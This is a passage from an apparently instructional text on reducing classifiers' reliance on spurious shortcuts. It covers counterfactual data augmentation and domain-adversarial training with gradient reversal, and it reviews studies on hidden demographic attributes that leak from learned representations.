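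In the 1,000-image example, suppose an editor adds a drain to every image without one, removes it from every image with one, and keeps the labels. The 475 images of diseased patients with drains then yield 475 edited images of diseased patients without drains. Together, the original and edited images give a balanced training set with 500 images for each combination of Y and Z, so the rule based on Z loses its advantage over the core rule. The counts are the same if the editor instead changes the lung from collapsed to healthy, or the reverse, and flips the label.

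Edits to Z train the classifier to ignore only Z, while edits to the core feature also remove shortcuts nobody has identified. Suppose the images carry a hospital's marker that predicts the disease. Changing the drain keeps the label the same, so the marker still predicts it. Changing the lung changes the label but not the marker, so the marker appears with both labels and stops being predictive. But edits to the core feature train the classifier to use only what the editor changed, so it can also learn to ignore real evidence that the editor didn't change.

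### Human edits to text

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to edit the core feature of film reviews, their sentiment. The workers reversed each review's sentiment while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. In one review of a sports film, for example, one of the "worst" scenes became one of the "wildest", and the rating rose from 3 stars to 8. Editing a review took about five minutes, and the whole study cost $10,778. The table shows the accuracy of a small recurrent network.

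| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revised | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The first row shows how much the network relied on words that have little to do with sentiment. The last row is weaker evidence that the edits help, because the same workers revised both the training and test reviews under the same instructions.

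The workers also revised pairs from SNLI, a collection like MNLI whose first sentences are photo captions. The right label depends on both sentences, yet a network given only the second sentence labeled 69% of the original pairs correctly. A network trained on the second sentences of both the original and revised pairs did little better than guessing, which shows that the edits had removed most of this shortcut from the data.

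Training on these edited pairs may not help on new kinds of text. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT, on 8,300 of the original and edited pairs. It did no better on MNLI, which draws on more varied text, than RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The edits helped only in comparison with training on the 1,700 original pairs alone, a much smaller set.

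One test added the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which doesn't change the correct label. Models trained on the edited data did worse on this test than models trained on either alternative, perhaps because the editors had often used negation to create contradictions. The edited data were also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data. Huang and colleagues concluded that there is no obvious reason to collect edits if an edit takes as long as writing a new example.

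Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, traced the problem to narrow edits. In one of their examples, an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to make a sentence about two children false. Changing "two" to "three" would also have made it false, but a classifier trained on the first edit learns only that the verb matters.

Their proof uses a linear classifier with two core features and a spurious one. If the edits flip only one core feature, the other keeps its old value while the label reverses. In the combined data, the unedited core feature then appears equally often with both labels, as does the spurious feature, so the best linear classifier gives both zero weight. When the edited feature carries a small enough part of the signal, this classifier performs worse than one trained without edits.

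RoBERTa showed the same pattern on real edits. After training on SNLI edits that only inserted words, it correctly classified 79.3% of new insertions, 67.8% of edits that replaced a few words and 55.0% of edits that changed a negation. After training on the same number of ordinary examples, it scored 74.9%, 75.2% and 69.3% on those three types of edit.

### Language models as editors

Language models make edits much cheaper, which weakens the objection about cost but not the one about variety. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) targets phrases that predict a label too well. In SNLI, for instance, whenever the second sentence of a pair contains "nobody is", it contradicts the first. The method keeps the second sentence and has a language model rewrite the first so that the label changes. The phrase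 then appears equally often with conflicting labels, so it no longer helps predict the label. Two language models, including the one that wrote the edits, then check each edit, and the method keeps only those that both approve.

The training set combined 14,631 original pairs that contained such phrases, their 14,631 edited versions and 29,262 ordinary pairs. The method drew new ordinary pairs on every pass through the data to keep the network from forgetting the original task. A small network's consistency, the share of pairs for which it labels both versions correctly, rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI data fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%. But the consistency test used 468 pairs from the same editing process, so it doesn't answer the question that Huang and colleagues raised about other kinds of text.

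*CoBA* (2025) allows larger changes. It breaks a text into subject-relation-object statements, alters some of them, and has a language model rebuild the text. Its results suggest that a dataset of edits generated for one classifier may not help another.

### Reward models

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used edited answers to train reward models to prefer good answers over merely long or well-formatted ones. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to identify the qualities that should decide between answers, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The language model then rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of these qualities, and the reward model is trained to prefer the better version. Creating these causal pairs is equivalent to editing the core feature.

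Crome also needs neutral pairs, which train the reward model to ignore style, but it creates them without editing the style at all. It takes two existing answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Since neither answers the question, the pair counts as a tie, and any difference in score must come from something irrelevant such as length. The loss for a tie is a pair-consistency loss:

tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

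Here Δ is the difference between the two scores, and the logistic function σ turns it into the probability of preferring one answer. The loss is lowest at Δ = 0 and grows roughly with Δ² near that point.

On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, Crome raised the accuracy of a reward model based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from 81.2% to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier augmentation method, reached 82.5%. On a second benchmark, which tests changes that should not matter, such as paraphrases and irrelevant code comments, Crome did best on 21 of the 23 kinds of change. Leaving out the neutral pairs lowered the results on both benchmarks. In a version that scores each answer separately, however, RRM did better than Crome on difficult chat questions (69.2% against 65.8%).

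Some of the gain may come from what the editing model had already learned about answer quality, because Gemini 2.0 Flash, a stronger language model, wrote the edits. When the smaller Gemma 3 27B wrote them instead, Crome's lead over RRM shrank to 2.7 percentage points (85.2% against 82.5%).

### Edits to images

Changing an image is harder, because the editor has to fill in whatever the change uncovers. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, used boxes or outlines that people had drawn around the object. One type of edit keeps the object and replaces the background, with the label unchanged. The other type removes the object and fills the gap to match the background. An empty lake has no correct label in a bird classifier, so the loss only penalises the original one:

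loss for a removed object = −log(1 − P(y | x̃))

On Waterbirds, Chang and colleagues measured accuracy separately on images with the usual background and with the reversed one.

| Training data | Usual background | Reversed background |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| Plus object removed, gap filled with shuffled pixels | 98.1% | 71.7% |
| Plus object removed, gap filled by a generative network | 95.2% | 85.6% |
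| Plus background replaced with noise | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Plus generative removal and noise backgrounds | 94.8% | 89.6% |

Whether removing the object helped or hurt depended on the quality of the filling. With only two classes, "not a waterbird" also means "landbird", so the loss pushes the prediction for an empty lake from a waterbird photograph towards "landbird". Most of the empty lakes come from waterbird photographs, which may explain the lower accuracy for birds on their usual backgrounds. The gains were much smaller on photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations. On these, the generative filling left AUC almost unchanged (0.701 against 0.702), possibly because the network that produced it had not been trained on similar photographs.

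Counterfactual generative networks create whole images instead of editing existing ones. Separate parts of the generator produce the object's shape, its texture and the background, each of which can come from a different class. A classifier can then train on images that combine, for example, the shape of one animal with the texture of another.

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, gave the edited images labels that look wrong. They first trained an ordinary classifier and picked a random target class for each image. They then searched for a small change that makes the classifier predict this class, by minimising

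‖x̃ − x‖² + γ·ℓ(x̃, ỹ) − τ·q(x̃, ỹ) + β·(number of values changed)

The term q estimates how typical the changed image is of the target class, which makes the change plausible. A second network learned only from the changed images, with the target classes as labels. An image that people would still call a waterbird could therefore have the label "landbird". Because the targets are random, neither the original bird nor its background predicts the label, and the network can learn only from the small changes.

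This network classified 86.5% of unchanged Waterbirds test images correctly, compared with 87.6% after ordinary training, but its worst-group accuracy was higher, at 76.1% compared with 65.0%. Versions without the plausibility term reached only 56.6% to 63.0% in the worst group. The result has no theoretical explanation yet, and it is surprising because the first classifier, which determines the changes, was itself prone to the shortcut.

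Some classifiers rely on too few cues even when those cues are genuine, for example by recognising a swan only from its head. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with subset-selected counterfactual augmentation. The method selects image regions one at a time, each time adding the region whose removal most shifts the prediction towards a competing class. It fills the selected regions with blurred or averaged content and trains on the result with the original label, using the augmentation loss above. The paper reported gains for CLIP, a pretrained image model, of 5.7% on ImageNet and 18.0% on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of objects in drawings and other renditions. The method does not distinguish core features from spurious ones, so it makes the classifier rely on more cues without removing any particular shortcut.

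### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation starts from the classifier's behaviour instead of a list of known shortcuts:

1. Train a classifier, the student, on the biased data.
2. For each image, generate a changed version that should move the student to another class.
3. Discard versions that fail to change the student's prediction or look unrealistic.
4. Have a teacher, either a person or another classifier, compare the two versions. If the core feature changed, the student was right to change its prediction, so discard the image. If only a spurious feature changed, add the image to the training data with its original label.
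5. Fine-tune the student on the enlarged dataset.

Generating the images used to be the bottleneck. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, made it faster with a disentangled diffusion autoencoder. A pretrained encoder, which stays fixed, turns the image into a vector z. A dictionary supplies directions v₁, v₂ and so on in this vector space, each of which ideally stands for one visual concept, such as hair colour. The edit moves z along one direction:

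z′ = z + (c′ₖ − cₖ)·vₖ

The coefficient cₖ is the strength of concept k in the image, and c′ₖ is the highest or lowest strength found in a validation set. An earlier version by Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, could reverse the sign of cₖ instead, but a fixed rule like this changes some images too little and makes others unrealistic. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, turns z′ back into an image. It also receives a code computed from the original image that preserves details such as pose and layout, so the result should be the same scene with one concept changed. On simple synthetic images, the method produced about 48 edits per second, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for methods that use gradients to search for each edit.

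The same tool can look for shortcuts. It approximates the student with a linear function of a few dictionary directions, edits images along each direction, and counts the edits that change the real student's prediction. An edit counts only if the encoder's output shows that the intended concept changed. In a task with fireboats, the linear approximation predicted that 444 edits along the "water jet" direction and 309 along another would change the student's prediction, but only 92 and 4 passed these checks. The teacher can then judge each direction once instead of every image.

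Bender and colleagues measured average group accuracy, the mean accuracy over all combinations of label and shortcut, before and after one round of this training.

| Task | Shortcut | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Numbers (is 128 among the numbers in the image?) | The number 713 | 74% | 87% |
| NICO++ (crocodile or lizard) | Surroundings | 57% | 64% |
| ImageNet (freight or passenger car) | Railway tracks | 96.4% | 97.2% |
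| ImageNet (fireboat or lifeboat) | Water jet | 95.5% | 98.1% |

The railway tracks were a newly discovered shortcut in ordinary ImageNet data, but few errors depended on them. Before the repair, the classifier misclassified only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. The water jet was a known shortcut that the researchers had strengthened by filtering the training images. As intended, the repair helped mostly on images without a jet, where accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1%. On images with a jet, it rose from 98.8% to 99.3%.

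The teacher in the first two tasks was a classifier without the bias, which a user would rarely have. In the ImageNet tasks, it was the paper's first author. Judging whole directions also works less well when they mix concepts. On CelebA, it meant that the training removed 21% of the remaining error instead of 33%.

### How the training fails

Edits often change more than Z. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a paraphrase can alter an answer's content, and many of Bender's railway edits rearranged the whole scene instead of adding tracks. Even a seemingly harmless trace of editing can let a network keep using the shortcut. Suppose that adding or removing a drain leaves a faint blur, and that a drain indicates disease 95% of the time in the original images and health 95% of the time in the edited ones. A network that detects the blur can learn to reverse the drain's meaning whenever the blur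 is present. It then labels 95% of the enlarged dataset correctly and gives both versions of every image the same prediction. The training losses are low, yet the network still relies on the drain in every real image.

A classifier with this problem has high accuracy on edited images but low accuracy on real images where Y and Z do not match. Another test is to run the editor without changing Z, which should leave the predictions the same. Some recent methods for reward models try to prevent the problem. By default, *DynaCF* (2026) accepts an edited response only if it shares at least 55% of its words or word pieces with the original. For some kinds of text, it also requires the numbers to stay the same. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a separate loss term for changes that all rewrites share, so that these changes are not confused with changes in length or confidence during training.

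An editor may also cover only one form of Z, for example by removing large drains but leaving thin ones, or removing "not" but leaving "never". The classifier then passes tests that use the same kind of edit and fails on the others. Keeping one form out of training and using it only for testing reveals this failure. In training, the variety of edits matters more than their number. Joshi and He found that, with the amount of data held fixed, accuracy on MNLI rose as the SNLI edits covered more types of change.

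Generators that produce counterfactual images can learn the same spurious association they are meant to remove. In CelebA, blond hair is correlated with being female and wearing makeup, and when an older diffusion autoencoder edited hair colour, it also changed gender and makeup. The edited images then repeat the bias of the original data. A separate classifier for gender or makeup can detect this problem if its output changes when the hair colour is edited.

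Edits written by people can also strengthen spurious correlations. Joshi and He found that the SNLI edits strengthened the association between negation words and contradiction, even though Kaushik and colleagues had found that the second sentences as a whole no longer predicted the label well. Counting how often individual words appear with each label is therefore useful, in addition to measuring the overall bias.

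Shortcuts that nobody thought to edit are the hardest to notice, because a classifier that uses them can still pass every test designed around the known Z. They show up as a drop in accuracy in a new hospital or on a new source of text. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for such shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model proposes surface patterns as short programs, such as a check for a certain word, and statistical tests keep those that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits each remaining pattern out of the text while preserving the meaning, to test whether the classifier's prediction depends on that pattern.

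BERT relied on nine of ten patterns in MNLI and RoBERTa on six, so a correlation in the data does not show that a particular classifier uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava used the edits only to identify the patterns each classifier relied on. To reduce that reliance, they balanced real examples with and without each pattern, which raised accuracy on HANS, a test of word-overlap shortcuts, by up to 12.6 percentage points. In sentiment classification, the method found correlated patterns but none that the classifier relied on, and balancing the data by the correlated patterns did not help. The method can find only patterns that a short program can detect, just as the search with a diffusion autoencoder can find only concepts in its dictionary.

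## Adversarial training against a nuisance predictor

Adversarial training requires only a record of the nuisance variable Z for each training example, whereas training on counterfactual examples requires a realistic copy of each input with Z changed. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict Z from the representation h(x), while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. If no classifier can recover Z from h(x), the label head cannot use it.

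The method comes from domain adaptation, which uses labelled examples from one source to train a classifier that also works on unlabelled examples from another. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) trained the adversary to predict which source an image came from. With labelled handwritten digits and unlabelled digits blended into colour photographs, the method raised accuracy on the blended digits from 57.5% to 81.5%. It did not help when the labelled images were handwritten digits and the unlabelled ones were photographed house numbers. When the method is used to suppress a shortcut, the adversary predicts Z instead of the source.

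### The objective and its three updates

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, set out the method in full. It has three parts: the encoder with weights θ_h, the label head with weights θ_c and the adversary with weights θ_a. Let L_y be the label head's average cross-entropy and L_z the adversary's. The objective is

E = L_y − λ·L_z

The encoder and label head minimise E, and the adversary maximises it. Since L_z has a minus sign, the adversary maximises E by making its own predictions of Z as good as possible. Training looks for a saddle point, where neither side can do better by changing its weights alone. With learning rate μ, the updates are:

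- Label head: θ_c ← θ_c − μ·∂L_y/∂θ_c
- Adversary: θ_a ← θ_a − μ·∂L_z/∂θ_a
- Encoder: θ_h ← θ_h − μ·(∂L_y/∂θ_h − λ·∂L_z/∂θ_h)

The first two updates are ordinary gradient descent. The third differs only in the minus sign before λ. Standard software backpropagates gradients from each loss and adds them where the branches meet, so without that sign the encoder would learn to make Z easier to predict.

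Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer leaves h(x) unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. No mathematical function does both, because the identity function has derivative 1, but software lets a programmer define the two passes separately. Ordinary gradient descent on L_y + L_z then carries out all three updates at once.

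### One training step in numbers

Suppose the representation consists of two numbers, h₁ = w₁x₁ and h₂ = w₂x₂, where x₁ measures the edge of the collapsed lung and x₂ the drain. Both encoder weights start at 1. The label head adds the two numbers (weights 1 and 1), and the adversary uses only the second (weights 0 and 1). The logistic function σ turns each score into a probability. The image shows a collapsed lung with a drain (x₁ = x₂ = 1, Y = 1, Z = 1). In this example, μ = 0.5 and λ = 1.

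1. The encoder outputs h = (1, 1). The label head gives the disease a probability of σ(2) = 0.881, and the adversary gives the drain a probability of σ(1) = 0.731.
2. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a score is the probability minus the true value. This is −0.119 for the label head and −0.269 for the adversary.
3. Both heads improve at their own tasks. The label head's weights rise to 1.060 each, and the adversary's weights rise to 0.134 and 1.134.
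4. The label loss gives the representation a gradient of (−0.119, −0.119). The adversary's loss gives it (0, −0.269), which the reversal layer turns into (0, +0.269). The sum is (−0.119, +0.150).
5. The encoder moves against this sum. The weight on the lung, w₁, rises to 1.060, and the weight on the drain, w₂, falls to 0.925.

Without the adversary, w₂, the weight on the drain, would have risen to 1.060, because the drain helps to predict the label. With the adversary but without the reversal, it would have risen to 1.194. Even with the reversal, the weight grows if λ is below about 0.44, because the label loss then outweighs the adversary's.

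After one step, the adversary can still detect the drain. It has improved too, and its new weights give the drain a probability of 0.767. If later steps pushed w₂ below zero, the adversary would start to predict Z incorrectly, but reversing the sign of its weight would correct this. Predictions that are always wrong reveal Z as fully as correct ones, so the encoder hides Z only when no choice of adversary weights predicts it better than chance.

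### What the optimum means

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, worked out what follows if even the best possible adversary fails. Their adversary takes the prediction f(x) as input, but the same argument applies to the representation h(x). The best adversary outputs the true probability of Z given h(x), so its average loss is the conditional entropy H(Z | h(X)), the uncertainty about Z that remains once h(x) is known. This is at most H(Z), the uncertainty without h(x), and equals it only if h(X) and Z are independent. So if the best adversary's loss is H(Z), the representation satisfies marginal independence.

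An adversary that also receives the true label can always use it to predict Z, so its benchmark is H(Z | Y). If it cannot beat that, the representation is independent of Z given Y. In the 1,000-image example, H(Z) is 0.693 and H(Z | Y) is 0.199. The label alone lets this adversary predict the drain with 95% accuracy, so 50% is the wrong target accuracy.

The result applies only to relations the adversary can detect. If a linear adversary fails to predict Z, that rules out only a linear relation between Z and the adversary's input. The result also does not guarantee that training will reach the optimum. Zhang and colleagues proved convergence to it only under assumptions about the shape of the loss that, as they acknowledge, most neural networks do not meet.

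### The argument from domain adaptation

Ganin and colleagues justified the method with a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues had proved in 2006. Leaving out terms that shrink as the data grow, it is

error on new domain ≤ error on training domain + divergence + β

The divergence measures how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart. If the best such classifier has error rate ε, the divergence is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is perfect. Adversarial training aims to reduce the divergence. For the bound to hold, the adversary must be able to represent every rule that the label head can. Otherwise, the label head could use a difference between domains that the adversary cannot detect.

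The last term, β, is the lowest total error that any single classifier can achieve on the two domains. Adversarial training does not control β, which can be large for shortcuts. Suppose one domain is the images with a drain and the other is the images without one. If the representation has the same distribution in both, every classifier has a total error of at least 0.90, by the same limit that forces a 45% error under marginal independence, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. The justification applies to shortcuts only when the label is about equally common in both groups, with or without rebalancing.

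### How strong to make λ

If λ is too small, the encoder keeps the shortcut, and if it is too large, the encoder destroys information that the label head needs. Early in training, the adversary's gradients are mostly noise, so Ganin and colleagues raised λ gradually:

λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

Here p is the share of training completed. λ rises quickly, reaching 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.85 after a quarter and 0.99 at the halfway point. The schedule applies only to the encoder, while the adversary trains at full speed throughout. Ganin and colleagues did not tune the constant 10, but later work has kept the schedule. *Investigation of generalization to unseen audio generation models* (2026) uses it to train a model that scores how well a generated sound matches its description, with an adversary that predicts which system generated the sound.

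Zhang and colleagues raised the weight throughout training, in proportion to the square root of the step count t. To prevent divergence, they decayed the predictor's learning rate as 1/t. Without these changes, training often got stuck at solutions closer to marginal independence than to the conditional independence they wanted.

Before each update, they also subtracted the part of the predictor's label gradient that points along the adversary's gradient, so that improving the label prediction would not also help the adversary. In the worked step, this would cancel the label loss's contribution to the update of w₂, so any positive λ would reduce the weight on the drain.

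On the census income task described earlier, this brought the error rates of women and men close together.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negatives | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, but much of the equality came from more false positives among women and more false negatives among men.

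Ganin and Lempitsky suggested choosing λ by looking for a low label error and a high adversary error. The experiments on tweets described below show that a high adversary error is an unreliable signal.

### The adversary's size and pace

An adversary that reads only the final prediction can be much smaller than one that reads a representation, because a representation can encode Z in many more ways than a single prediction can. Ganin and colleagues' adversary read the representation and, for most image tasks, had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, a choice they called arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues' adversary read only the prediction and was little more than a logistic regression, with separate weights for each true label.

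An adversary's loss measures how well the encoder has hidden Z only if the adversary is close to optimal for the current encoder. Many recent methods therefore let the adversary learn faster. For example, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) hides gender using an adversary with a separate optimiser and five times the encoder's learning rate. Other methods give the adversary more updates per step.

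*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which presents a defence against attacks on language models, goes further and trains the two sides in separate, alternating periods, starting with the adversarial classifier and then switching to the main network. This worked better than a gradient reversal layer. The suggested reason is that the two sides need large gradients at different times. If the adversary correctly gives a drain a probability of 0.99, the gradient at the adversary's score is only 0.01. A small gradient is fine for the adversary, which has little left to learn, but the encoder needs a large one because it has the most to remove at this point.

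Ganin and Lempitsky had already described a possible remedy, in which the encoder minimises the adversary's loss for the wrong value of Z instead of maximising its loss for the right one. The gradient at the score is then 0.99 in the same situation. They saw no significant improvement in their experiments, so weak gradients may matter only in some settings.

A linear adversary can avoid falling behind the model altogether, because a standard regression formula gives its best weights directly. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) uses one to look for a linear relation between a model's prediction errors and another variable. This adversary cannot detect nonlinear relations. Instability remains a common complaint about larger adversaries. *BLIND* (2022), which presents a method for removing bias without demographic labels, reports trying adversarial training as a baseline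 and abandoning it because it was "highly unstable and impractical".

### Hiding Z without hiding the label

A standard adversary also penalises the encoder for keeping useful information. In the 1,000-image example, the adversary can predict the drain with 95% accuracy from the diagnosis alone, so the encoder can defeat it only by removing information about the diagnosis too. For this reason, *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021) argues for conditional independence, which a perfect classifier satisfies even when Y and Z are associated.

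A marginal adversary can also make a classifier use Z more directly. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the inputs were Z and u, a noisy measurement that tends to be higher when Z = 1. An ordinary logistic regression gave both a weight of 0.7. With the adversary, the weight on u was 0.6 and the weight on Z was −0.6, which cancelled the part of u that came from Z. Deleting Z from the inputs would not have removed its influence, because u would still have depended on it. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* similarly warns that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features and make a classifier less robust when the association between those features and the label changes.

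One solution is to give the adversary the true label along with the representation. Finding the diagnosis in h(x) then doesn't help the adversary predict the nuisance, so training doesn't push the encoder to remove it. But adding the label as another input may not be enough. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) found that the best linear boundary between two demographic groups differed clearly from one class to another, and from the boundary for all classes together. The paper therefore proposes an adversary that can learn a different rule for each class.

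The other solution is to rebalance the adversary's data. With the weights from the earlier example, the diagnosis no longer predicts the drain. Ganin and colleagues drew half of each batch from each domain, which balances Z but does not remove an association between Y and Z.

Both solutions depend on rare cases, such as the 25 diseased patients without a drain. An adversary trained on so few may memorise them instead of learning what distinguishes them.

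### Tweets that still revealed their writers

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an adversary's failure to predict an attribute means that the information is gone. They trained a small recurrent network on about 160,000 tweets per experiment to predict either a tweet's sentiment, using emojis as labels, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. They removed the emojis and mentions from the text beforehand.

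The attributes to hide were the writer's race, gender and age (18 to 34, or 35 and over). The race labels were a proxy from an earlier model, which had used the writers' location and wording to classify their English as African-American or standard. Every dataset was balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time and the attributes had no association with the task.

During adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there, which would normally count as success. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained an attacker, a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. The attacker was more accurate than the adversary in all four settings. In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, while the attacker's was 56.0%.

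| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Adversarial training reduced leakage, measured as the attacker's accuracy above 50%, by more than half for race in the sentiment task but by only about a sixth for gender. On 166,000 further tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker for race in the sentiment task was even more accurate, at 59.7%.

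Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. They increased its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raised λ from 1 to as much as 5, and trained up to ten adversaries at once. The table shows the lowest attacker accuracy they achieved with each change.

| Task and hidden attribute | Standard adversary | Larger adversary | Larger λ | Several adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
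| Sentiment, race | 56.0% | 56.2% | 57.3% | 54.8% |
| Mention, gender | 58.5% | 55.4% | 54.9% | 54.1% |
| Mention, age | 57.3% | 54.3% | 53.2% | 55.7% |

No setting worked best in every case or reduced the attacker's accuracy to 50%, and combining the changes did not help. Stronger adversarial pressure also made training unstable. At λ = 5, the sentiment classifier did no better than guessing, and with ten adversaries the model could not learn the main task.

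The results were worse when race and sentiment were associated in the training data, as in a typical shortcut. Adversarial training reduced the attacker's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%, but larger adversaries and larger values of λ raised it again. Using five adversaries together reduced the attacker's accuracy to 58.6%, but accuracy on sentiment fell from 76.8% to 71.5%. The attacker trained on balanced tweets because it could otherwise have predicted race from the sentiment.

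### Why a fresh attacker finds more

The adversary and the attacker had the same architecture and the same data, so size does not explain the attacker's success. One difference is that the adversary trains against an encoder that keeps changing, while the attacker trains on a frozen one. Suppose the encoder represents a drain as +1 and no drain as −1, and then swaps the two. An adversary that learned the old code is wrong about every image until it adapts. If the encoder keeps swapping, the adversary's accuracy may average 50%, even though an attacker trained on any one frozen version would be right every time.

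The adversary's loss also affects only the features that the adversary currently uses. In the worked step, the adversary's weight on h₁ was zero, so its loss had no effect on how the encoder computed h₁. If h₁ also contained some information about the drain, that information would have remained. An attacker doesn't start from the adversary's weights, so it can learn to use that information. This may explain why several adversaries with different starting weights often worked better than one.

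These explanations are probably incomplete. Elazar and Goldberg tried resetting the adversary regularly and training it for a while before its gradients reached the encoder, both of which should have helped if its main problem were outdated weights. They also tried deeper adversaries and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), but saw no further improvement from any of these changes.

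They also tested whether the encoder had hidden the attributes only in the tweets it trained on. It had failed to hide them even there, since attackers recovered the attributes from held-out parts of the encoder's training data with 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy. Rare words seem to be part of the reason. The tweets whose writers' race the attackers consistently got right contained rarer words than the others, and such words may appear too seldom in training for the network to learn to hide what they reveal.

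Most of the leakage, however, came from the recurrent part of the network, which combines the words. Elazar and Goldberg swapped parts between an ordinary encoder and one trained against five adversaries. The attacker's accuracy was 67.8% with the ordinary recurrent part and the adversarially trained word vectors, and 59.3% with the adversarially trained recurrent part and the ordinary word vectors.

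### Does the leakage generalise?

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned what the attackers had found. They repeated the gender and age experiments, then applied the same attackers to other texts. After adversarial training, the attackers' accuracy for gender was 53.7% on the original collection, 52.6% and 50.7% on two other sets of tweets, and between 48.3% and 50.0% on blogs, reviews and other social media. For age, it was 53.5% on the original collection, about 50% on reviews and social media, and 55.1% on blogs.

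Attackers on the ordinary encoder generalised just as poorly, with an accuracy for age of 67.9% on the original tweets but at most 51.0% on other data. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the attackers had mostly learned patterns specific to the original tweets, and that these patterns would not bias the classifier's decisions about new people.

This weakens the evidence that gender and age leak, but Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, where the leakage was largest. They also applied an already trained attacker to new texts. An attacker trained on blogs might still recover gender from the representations of blogs, if the encoder represents it differently there. Poor transfer therefore shows only that one rule for recovering Z does not generalise, and Z may still be present.

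### Predicting age from gene activity

The same gap between adversary and attacker has appeared in biology. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity. They trained an adversary to predict each sample's sex, tissue, measurement platform and source dataset. To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times per training step and updated the encoder to hide these attributes only twice. They also used low learning rates for both and waited 50 passes through the data before deciding when to stop.

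The adversary's loss rose and then settled, and its predictions became less correlated with the true attributes. Yet a newly trained logistic regression could still recover considerable information about them. The adversary had several layers and a separate branch for each attribute, making it much more complex than the logistic regression, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the gap. The extra updates had not closed it either.

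Paul and colleagues varied the adversary's weight from 0 to 50. The attacker usually, but not always, did worse as the weight rose. Differences in prediction error between tissues first shrank and then sometimes grew again, probably because a large weight also removed information about age. Paul and colleagues attribute the remaining leakage partly to the association between the attributes and age, because hiding an attribute completely would also hide some information useful for predicting age. A conditional adversary would avoid part of this conflict.

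The network's average error still varied less between datasets when it was trained with the adversary than without it, even though the attributes Z remained recoverable from its representation.

### Running a fresh-attacker test

A test for leakage therefore has to be separate from the adversary. Together, these experiments suggest the following procedure:

1. Finish training and freeze the encoder.
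2. Rebalance the attacker's data so that Y does not predict Z, or train a separate attacker within each class.
3. Train several new attackers, from a linear one to one at least as large as the adversary, with different starting weights and samples.
4. Test them on people the encoder has not seen, and if possible on data from another source. Train another attacker on the new source as well, since the encoder may represent Z differently there.
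5. Compare the results with an attacker on an ordinarily trained encoder, which shows how much the adversary removed, and with one trained on shuffled values of Z, which shows what chance looks like.

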